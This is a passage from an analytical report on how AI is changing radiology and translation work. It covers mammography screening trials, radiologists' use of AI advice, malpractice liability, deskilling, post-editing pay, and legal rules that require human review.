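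A previous technology did have that effect. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the waiting time for an X-ray report after a visit to the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Doctors then ordered more imaging, which rose by 60% per insured American between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases total use. But scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images were not the only cause.

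Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, expects something similar from AI. He estimated how each type of software would affect each of a radiologist's tasks and concluded that AI could cut the hours radiologists work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the saving would come from software drafting reports and clearing some normal X-rays and mammograms on its own. He thinks growth in the number of scans will probably more than offset the saving.

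His central estimate doesn't support that conclusion at recent growth rates. If each scan takes 33% less time, the number of scans has to rise by 49% in five years to keep total hours the same. Growth of 31% in six years is about 25% in five, so total hours would fall by about 16%. His conclusion is more plausible if adoption is slow, and he considers his projection the upper end of what is likely because few organisations will adopt every tool. He also acknowledges that many of his inputs are his own judgement.

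### The second reader in Swedish breast screening

AI has replaced a good deal of human reading in breast screening. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and difficult cases or disagreements go to a joint discussion or a third reader. Mousa cites a review in which double reading found more cancers and called back slightly fewer healthy women, while the early marking software found no more cancers and called back more women.

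The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether modern AI could take over most of the second reading of mammograms. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations fell into each score.
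2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas, which the readers were to look at only after they had read the images themselves.
4. The riskiest 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
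5. A radiologist made the decision on every woman, or took a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results. It covers interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

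| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (recalls minus cancers) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

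Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman than ordinary screening, with almost the same number of false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. A human still did the first reading of every examination. Radiologists did about 8,200 further readings in the AI group, some 86% fewer than the roughly 56,800 in the ordinary group.

It is uncertain how much patients gained from the detection of the 76 extra cancers. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous tumour one screening round earlier is valuable, but treating a harmless one harms the patient. It is fairly reassuring that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not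 spread to the lymph nodes, and that the trial found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the early form most likely to be harmless.

The trial mainly tested whether AI made interval cancers more common. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of their confidence interval was 18%, so AI narrowly passed. All the women had their mammograms on one manufacturer's machines, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. Results elsewhere also favoured AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than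 MASAI.

### A larger trial in Britain

Britain is preparing a bigger trial. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced that nearly 700,000 women would take part at 30 sites. ISRCTN's later trial record, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 and a planned enrolment start of May 2026.

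The trial, called EDITH, compares ordinary double reading with two ways of using AI. In one, AI reads the images after a single human expert to look for cancers the expert missed. In the other, AI reads first, and one or two experts follow depending on the risk it finds, much as in Sweden. At least one person reads every image in all three groups. The trial tests whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without causing more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, so the results should depend less on a single company's software than MASAI's do.

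The government said that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. Figures from Norway suggest that it would free only a little of each one's time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* found that Norway's breast radiologists spent 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms in 2024, or 6.5 person-years for about 247,000 examinations. A 44% cut would save less than three person-years nationwide. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so at the Norwegian rate the same cut would save about 24 person-years. British readers may be slower, but they would have to be several times slower for the saving to reach hundreds of full-time posts.

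In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so AI can usually eliminate a reading only by replacing the one person who looks at the image.

### What could end the growth

Autonomous reading would increase capacity most. In the earlier example, AI that did all the reading would cut time per scan by 40% and raise capacity by 67%. Capacity would triple based on Langlotz's figure for how radiologists spend their time, but his figure includes some procedures that software can't do.

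There is already some evidence that software could read certain scans alone. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI as the only reader found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Langlotz cites studies in which AI could pick out up to half of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal. A health service could let software clear these and send the rest to people, even if no machine could read everything.

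The FDA sets a higher standard for autonomous tools than for those that assist a doctor. Makers of autonomous tools must show that the software will reject any scan it isn't equipped to read, such as a blurred one. One of the few to qualify, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of that damage, and it has to refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Autonomous tools are also harder to adopt because malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

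Demand could also stop growing fast enough to use the extra capacity. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports projections in which the supply of American radiologists grows by nearly 26% by 2055 and the use of imaging by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan. The shortage persists in these projections because supply and use grow at roughly the same rate. If AI also raised each radiologist's capacity by 25%, total capacity would grow by about 58%, far more than the projected growth in use.

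Today's backlog would absorb some of the difference, and quicker results might lead doctors to order more scans, as they did after film disappeared. But faster reading doesn't make scanners or technologists cheaper, or give more patients a reason to be scanned. Demand for scans could therefore grow less in response to AI than it did in response to digital images, which came as the scanners themselves were getting faster.

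Payment rules may matter as much as the technology. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that let software read a scan alone would save the radiologist's time but lose that payment. If the programmes began to pay for AI-only readings, hospitals would have a reason to adopt them, starting with the X-rays and mammograms that software can already identify as normal.

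Insurers could also limit the number of scans. Rula, who directs the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, wants policymakers to monitor whether the scans doctors order are appropriate. But there is little reason to expect a sharp fall in scans, given past attempts to limit them. Langlotz notes that imaging use kept growing after the federal government required software that advises doctors on which scans to order, and he assumes that better versions would reduce orders for advanced scans by only about 3%.

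## Radiology: whether doctors improve the machine's reading, and who answers for it

When software has already read a scan, the radiologist who signs the report takes responsibility if the reading is wrong, and she may also make it more accurate. Arguments for keeping her often treat these roles as one, but a doctor can fill either without the other.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The best-known experiment on the first point, which first circulated in 2023, used an AI that is now old. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that sees only the image. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

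- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results
- the X-ray and the AI's probability for each abnormality
- the X-ray, the history and the AI's probabilities

For each abnormality, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers, and "accuracy" here means agreement with them.

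The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. They also took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the predictions. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The researchers also calculated how well an ideal reader could do by combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's. They used a measure called AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the abnormality than to a random patient without it. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination scored 0.88. The radiologists' predictions contained some information that the AI's didn't, but even perfect use of it would have raised the score only a little.

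### Why good advice didn't help

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes by the radiologists. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight ("automation neglect"), and they treated it as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same image.

Their model works with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean a probability of 10%. In the version closest to the data,

odds after advice = odds before advice × L^b

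L is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. The exponent b is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence. A perfect reasoner uses b = 1 and calculates L after allowing for what she has already seen. A radiologist who neglects the AI uses a b below 1.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides from the patient's history that it is harmless, and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 9. The AI also detects the shadow. Taken alone, its prediction would multiply the odds by 4, but because she has already considered the shadow, it should multiply them by only 1.2. The correct odds are therefore 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%. If she treats the prediction as new evidence and gives it half weight, she multiplies the odds by 4^0.5 = 2 and arrives at 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is too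 far towards the AI's prediction even though she underweighted it.

The AI's advice can do harm because radiologists count the same evidence twice. Neglect alone could only have made the advice less useful than it should be. In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved accuracy when they showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate, and made those already confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

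Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The trained manager in the chess simulation improved its team similarly, by choosing which partner should decide each move. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, so training might change how cases should be assigned.

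People other than radiologists also underweight AI advice, including advice that isn't given as a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found this in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation.

Clinical history is a less secure advantage for radiologists. It helped them partly because CheXpert couldn't read it, and a general model that reads the referring doctor's notes along with the image would remove some of that advantage.

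### Evidence from newer tools

In ordinary hospital work, radiologists come to accept the AI's findings more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

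Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of accuracy, because few reading errors lead to a death. Follow-up scans are better evidence. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of later scans done within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, but others may have been right, since doctors treat clots and many patients with an uncertain diagnosis never have a second scan.

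One remedy is to tell radiologists when the AI is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes a study of mammograms presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and about 95% with an AI that showed how uncertain it was. Showing uncertainty addresses the weakness that Agarwal and colleagues found, but the size of the gain may not carry over to a clinic, because the test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers than real screening does. With standard AI, only 71% of the mammograms classified as negative were truly free of cancer. In real screening, about 97% of mammograms are normal, so even classifying all of them as negative would give a higher figure.

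Nina Kottler, a radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging that using generative AI to draft whole reports made reporting about 20% more efficient for CT and 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. These figures measure speed and don't show whether the finished reports were more accurate.

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it. But the radiologists with AI had rules for acting on its score. The job is harder for radiologists who get a probability without a rule for using it.

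### Who may sign, and who gets paid

Medicare and Medicaid insist on a physician's final reading. Private insurers in the United States have also been reluctant to accept reports without human oversight, and they often cover only tools that assist a doctor, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Most changes in 2026 added AI to the radiologist's work without removing the radiologist. In August, Medicare approved an extra payment for hospitals that use Aidoc's AI tool on eligible inpatients (Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*, 2026), so hospitals can be paid for the software as well as for the doctor. The tool checks CT scans for a range of urgent findings so that radiologists can read the urgent scans first.

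Such payments are still exceptions. AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill* quotes a sponsor complaining that Medicare has no consistent way of paying for AI. The bill would put every FDA-approved AI device into a special payment class for hospital outpatients for at least five years.

The FDA has also moved towards software that writes reports. In June 2026 it gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for a more general model (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Both products write drafts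 for a doctor to finish.

The European Union splits the decision differently. A product needs a CE mark, the certificate that lets a company sell it across the EU, but member states decide which professionals may take clinical responsibility for an examination and what their health services pay for. Screening programmes also have guidelines, so a product can have its CE mark years before any programme is allowed to use it as intended.

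### The first mammograms that no doctor reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the first clearance of its kind for breast screening. IDx-DR had reached the same level of independence in eye screening years earlier.

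The certificate covers only organised screening, so a woman who has found a lump still gets a radiologist. The software may report only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study tested a different use of the software. Radiologists still did the reading in that German study, so it isn't direct evidence that the software is safe to use without a radiologist.

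Vara credits the certificate mostly to a monitoring system. At each site the system tracks the equipment, the cancers found and the women recalled, and it switches the site back to full human reading if a figure leaves its permitted range. Vara says this also meets the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight here means that people supervise the software's overall results, and nobody checks individual mammograms.

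The company itself doesn't expect programmes to adopt the product right away, but the possible reduction in reading is large. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations with another AI product. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI classified as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would have made up for those misses by finding more cancers in the rest.

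### What mock jurors punish

Issue Number One cites a 2024 survey in which more than 38% of American radiologists had faced at least one malpractice suit.

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how an AI's opinion would affect such a case. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and asked whether the radiologist was liable. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), one group read nothing about AI. The other four read that the radiologist had used an AI, and their accounts differed in whether it had found the abnormality and whether they gave its error rate. The table combines figures from Medicine@Brown (2025) and AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

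| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% | – |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | – |

If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 130 people. With groups that size, the gap of 23 percentage points between the second and third rows for the brain bleed is far too large to be chance. The gap of about 6 points between the first two rows could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that agreeing with an AI protects a radiologist better than having no AI.

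A radiologist puts herself at risk when she overrules an alarm. Suppose she believes 100 alarms are false and is right about 98 of them. If she overrules them all, she misses disease in two patients whose records include the AI's warning. If she accepts them all, 98 healthy people go for further tests, at their own or their insurers' expense. She therefore has an incentive to accept alarms even when her judgment is good. The falling rejection rate in Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospitals fits this incentive, though the radiologists may just have learned that the tool was usually right.

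In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors the AI's error rate removed the penalty. That defence will weaken as AI improves, because a radiologist can't point to a high false-alarm rate if the tool no longer has one.

In a follow-up study, 282 participants judged a case in which an AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage after receiving a clot-dissolving drug. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. Real trials have expert witnesses and jurors who deliberate together, so the percentages in both studies are poor predictors of verdicts, but radiologists and their insurers may still respond to the findings.

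How much of the liability should fall on others is unsettled. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, argued that developers and hospitals should share responsibility with physicians. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its reason, which was that doctors have little control over how companies build AI and hospitals deploy it. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be better placed to shield themselves. If he is right, radiologists will remain liable for errors they had little chance of preventing.

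### Losing the skill, or never learning it

A doctor can catch the machine's errors only if she can still read without it. The most direct evidence that this ability can decline comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced it and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the patients examined before the introduction and in 22.4% of those examined after.

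The doctors were experienced, and the change came within months. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. Steering a camera through the bowel is also a different skill from reading a still image.

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill, a problem Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. A trainee who always sees the AI's answer first gets less practice at working through a hard case and finding out why she was wrong. Wu argues this without measuring it, and asks for studies of what happens to trainees.

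There is better evidence that inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This automation bias is compatible with the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found, because people can give too little weight to advice on average and still follow it when they should doubt it.

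A radiologist who loses skill can still sign reports, but she catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If the radiologist finds half of those 10, 5 patients go home with a missed cancer. If she finds only one, 9 do. A patient or a court can't tell from the signature how skilled the radiologist was. Patients can still sue the less skilled one, but they get hardly any second opinion from her.

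The same problem affects Vara's safety system, which hands all the reading back to radiologists when something goes wrong. That works only if they have kept in practice at reading the mammograms the software normally clears.

Wu suggests that trainees read each scan before they see the AI's answer. Practising radiologists could do the same, and the follow-up jury study suggests that reading twice may also reduce their liability. But reading twice takes time that the hospital bought the AI to save.

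### Patient protection or protected income

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he was ready to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he sees a chance to spend less on radiologists, whose pay has risen with demand for scans. On this view, the signature rule mainly makes hospitals buy an expensive service they could partly do without.

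The doctors' union in his hospitals called on management to "value healers over algorithms" and argued that AI should strengthen physicians' judgment, not replace it (Doctors Council, 2026). These hospitals serve poor neighbourhoods, and their patients would be among the first to have scans that no doctor reads.

Both sides have money at stake, so their motives don't show which is right. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology also opposes letting other health workers interpret scans. Its objection to sharing the work is therefore older and broader than AI. One would expect this of a profession protecting its income, but also of one that believes its training matters.

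There is a strong case for making someone answerable for a reading, because an injured patient needs someone who must explain the error and pay compensation. That could be a hospital or a manufacturer, and the American Medical Association already wants both to share the responsibility. Accountability alone doesn't require a doctor to look at every image. That requirement depends on whether her reading makes the result more accurate. The evidence that it does is strongest where the AI's result is uncertain or the doctor has information about the patient that the AI lacks. It is weakest for mammograms that a well-tested program classifies as clearly normal, but Medicare's payment rule treats these the same as the other cases.

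## Translation: the role that shrank to checking, certifying and style

A company can publish a machine's German translation of its website without a translator's approval. Most translators have no equivalent of the American payment rule that requires a physician to read every scan. Clients who do hire translators increasingly want them to correct a machine's draft, which the industry calls post-editing, or to certify that a translation is accurate.

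### How good the machines are

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests translation systems every year on new texts. In 2025 professional annotators marked the errors in both machine and human translations and, for most language pairs, scored each translation from 0 to 100. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The table shows eight of the 15.

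| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language pair had its own annotators. Humans had their clearest leads in Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers and so less text for machines to learn from. But scarce text can't fully explain the results, since humans also won in Japanese and lost in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little online text. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote the standard Arabic of newspapers instead of the dialect.

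The human translators were professionals, but nobody revised their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would expect. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that between 19% and 87% of segments in WMT's human translations from 2022 to 2024 contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A machine that beats such a translation has beaten ordinary professional work, not the best a careful team could do. For English to German, the only pair with human translations in all three years, the better-placed human translation fell from first place in 2022 and 2023 to sixth in 2024.

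WMT made its 2026 test harder, and human translators did better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the annotators' ratings for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries, and post-edited translation came second or eighth, depending on how one averages the scores. These results don't mean that humans have regained the lead in general, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs, and humans had already won three of those (English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese) in 2025.

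The kind of text matters as much as the language. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own system, in which seven models translated each document and scoring software picked one version. Annotators rated its news translations about as highly as post-edited ones, and its translations of software text about as highly as human work from scratch. On spoken material, it scored 14 to 20 points below the humans. Much of that gap arose because the scoring software picked poor translations. When the software picked a version by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spoken translations averaged 80.1, compared with 83.4 for humans on a different set of recordings.

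For news and software text in the major languages, then, a client has little reason to pay someone to start from a blank page.

### Jobs that nobody created

The best evidence on employment concerns Google Translate, an older and weaker tool. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released the Translate app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more.

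A simple comparison of this kind can mislead because a city with many recent immigrants may use Google Translate heavily and also hire many translators, which would hide any negative effect of the app on translator employment. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects translator employment only by changing how much people use Google Translate, and looked only at the differences in use that this factor explains. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. The negative relationship held up, though no statistical test can fully prove that an instrument affects employment only through Google Translate use.

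The estimated loss is about 28,000 translator jobs that employers would otherwise have created, not 28,000 layoffs. For example, if an occupation grows from 50,000 workers to 62,000 instead of 90,000, it is 28,000 jobs short, but all the original workers may still be employed. The loss affects people who would have become translators but did something else, and most of them will never know that a machine affected them.

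The estimate is a poor guide to what happens next because, for most of the period, people used Google Translate to get the gist of a text. Large language models became widely available only at the end of 2022. A tool whose translations professional annotators prefer to a professional's can replace jobs that Google Translate couldn't. But the older tool had already hurt workers outside the profession. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

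Existing work is now being cut too. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. For *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed 41 translators in the spring of 2025, and 51.2% described falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work. One large internet company had closed its translation department, and a state-owned enterprise had given its translators secretarial duties. Mao and Zheng recruited through LinkedIn, and 39 of the 41 translators were Chinese, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

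Employment figures can also miss much of the change. More than half of the translators who answered the Quebec survey are freelancers, and a freelancer who loses a third of her work still counts as a translator.

### What post-editing involves

A translator working from scratch reads a sentence and writes it in another language. A post-editor starts with a machine's draft, which saves her typing and looking up words. But she has to read both the original and the draft, compare them, decide whether any difference matters, make a change if necessary and check that the change fits the rest of the text.

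That reading doesn't get much shorter as machines improve, because the post-editor still has to compare every sentence with the original, even if fewer need correcting. Suppose a leaflet should tell patients not to stop taking their tablets, and the machine leaves out the "not". The sentence is still fluent, and she can see the error only by checking the original. If one sentence in fifty contains such an error, she has to compare all fifty to find it.

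People can easily do this work too quickly. WMT's 2025 annotators, who only had to mark errors and give a score, spent about one second per word of the original in most language pairs. For English to Ukrainian, they spent 0.3 seconds. At 240 words a minute, reading one text alone takes 0.25 seconds per word, so these annotators can hardly have read both versions carefully. But more time didn't guarantee agreement. The English-to-Chinese annotators took 1.5 seconds per word, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.23.

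In the 2026 ratings, annotators marked 0.81 errors per segment in post-edited translations and 1.22 in translations from scratch, but slightly more of the post-edited errors were major (0.36 against 0.30). Post-editors may be fixing small faults and overlooking some serious but fluent ones. The evidence is weak because the two groups of human translations mostly covered different language pairs.

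### What post-editing pays

Clients usually pay translators by the word, and they pay less per word for post-editing because they expect it to go faster. The translator's hourly income is

hourly income = words per hour × rate per word

Suppose a client pays a translator 60% of the full rate to edit a machine draft. She has to work 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast to earn what she did before. If the draft makes her only 1.4 times as fast, her hourly income falls by 16% (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84), and the client gets the gain from her higher productivity.

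These numbers are invented, but translators describe the same bargaining. Freelancers in Mao and Zheng's study often received AI drafts to edit at a lower rate, and part-time translators had to negotiate with clients who assumed that AI had made the work faster. One client asked a translator to disclose any use of AI and then paid less.

Many translators have tried to avoid post-editing machine translations. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 survey in France in which 57% said they refused it because it was dull or badly paid. In a 2025 British survey, post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average, and more than half for nearly a fifth of them. Those who did more of it thought their pay was less fair. Post-editing may have caused this discontent, or translators who can't find better-paid work may be more likely to accept it.

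### Can software check the translation too?

If checking is the role that remains, it matters whether machines can check translations too. The older scoring programs are unreliable. When Kanojia and colleagues used them to choose the best version of each document, about 150 of the 3,277 choices were in the wrong language. For Kazakh, the programs picked fluent Russian 51 times out of 198. Anyone who reads Kazakh would have noticed immediately, but a simple language detector was enough to fix the problem. A subtler failure was harder to fix. One of the programs rated Google's TranslateGemma the best of the seven models, but human annotators gave TranslateGemma's selected translations an average score of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for Gemini's.

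*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some checking tasks, language models agree with human annotators as well as the humans agree with each other. This is a modest standard when humans often disagree, but it may be good enough for a client deciding whether to pay for a human check. One manager in Mao and Zheng's study, who adapts games for other countries, already lets AI draft, review and revise the translations with no human step in between.

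Automatic judges can also rank translations differently from people. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had GPT-4.1 mini mark errors in the 2026 translations. On average, it ranked post-edited human translations 1.3 and human translations from scratch 13.3. In the two language pairs with both kinds, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the post-edited version came first and the version from scratch came 15th. Human annotators ranked translation from scratch first overall.

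Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4.1 mini may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to translations that depart from the structure of the original. If the second is right, a company that relied on such a model to judge translations would push its translators to write more like machines. GPT-4.1 mini is small and fairly old, so a stronger model might not have this bias.

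### Certified and court translation

A certified translation comes with a signed statement from the translator. American immigration authorities, for example, require an English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that she is competent to translate it. A machine can't make that declaration, so the law would preserve this role even if the machine's draft were flawless.

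The American immigration rule protects only part of the translator's work. It doesn't require a professional licence or restrict how she produces the text. She can have a machine translate a birth certificate, check the names and dates, and sign. Part of her fee then pays her to take responsibility for a text she would once have spent an hour writing.

Professional titles also give limited protection. Quebec reserves the title "certified translator" for members of its professional body, but anyone may translate, so a client who doesn't need the title can hire someone without it or use a machine. In the Quebec survey, nearly 92% of the translators who gave their status were certified, yet reports of lost work were common.

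Translating court documents is harder to automate because a mistake can affect someone's freedom or property, and both sides may examine the wording. A judge needs a translator who can explain under questioning why they chose one word over another, so the legal role also requires knowing both languages well enough to defend the choice.

### The American health rule

A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act is one of the clearest legal requirements for a human check. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. They may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

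- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A surgical consent form needs review, but a parking notice probably doesn't. The reviewer has to know both languages, translate accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality.

The health regulation's translation requirement has survived two changes that might have ended it. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on help for people with limited English, but this did not repeal the regulation, which rests on a statute. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in force. The government could still remove the requirement by rewriting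 the regulation.

The rule guarantees that someone reviews the text, but not that anyone earns as much from it as a translator used to. Suppose a hospital used to pay for 100 hours of translation a month, and reviewing a machine's draft takes 40% as long as translating. The rule now guarantees only 40 hours of work, and the hospital would need 2.5 times as much critical text to bring that back to 100. Cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them in the early 2000s, and every extra scan needed a radiologist. Cheaper translation also leads people to translate more, but much of the extra text is in places such as web pages and product reviews, which nobody has to sign.

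### Medical and legal texts outside the rules

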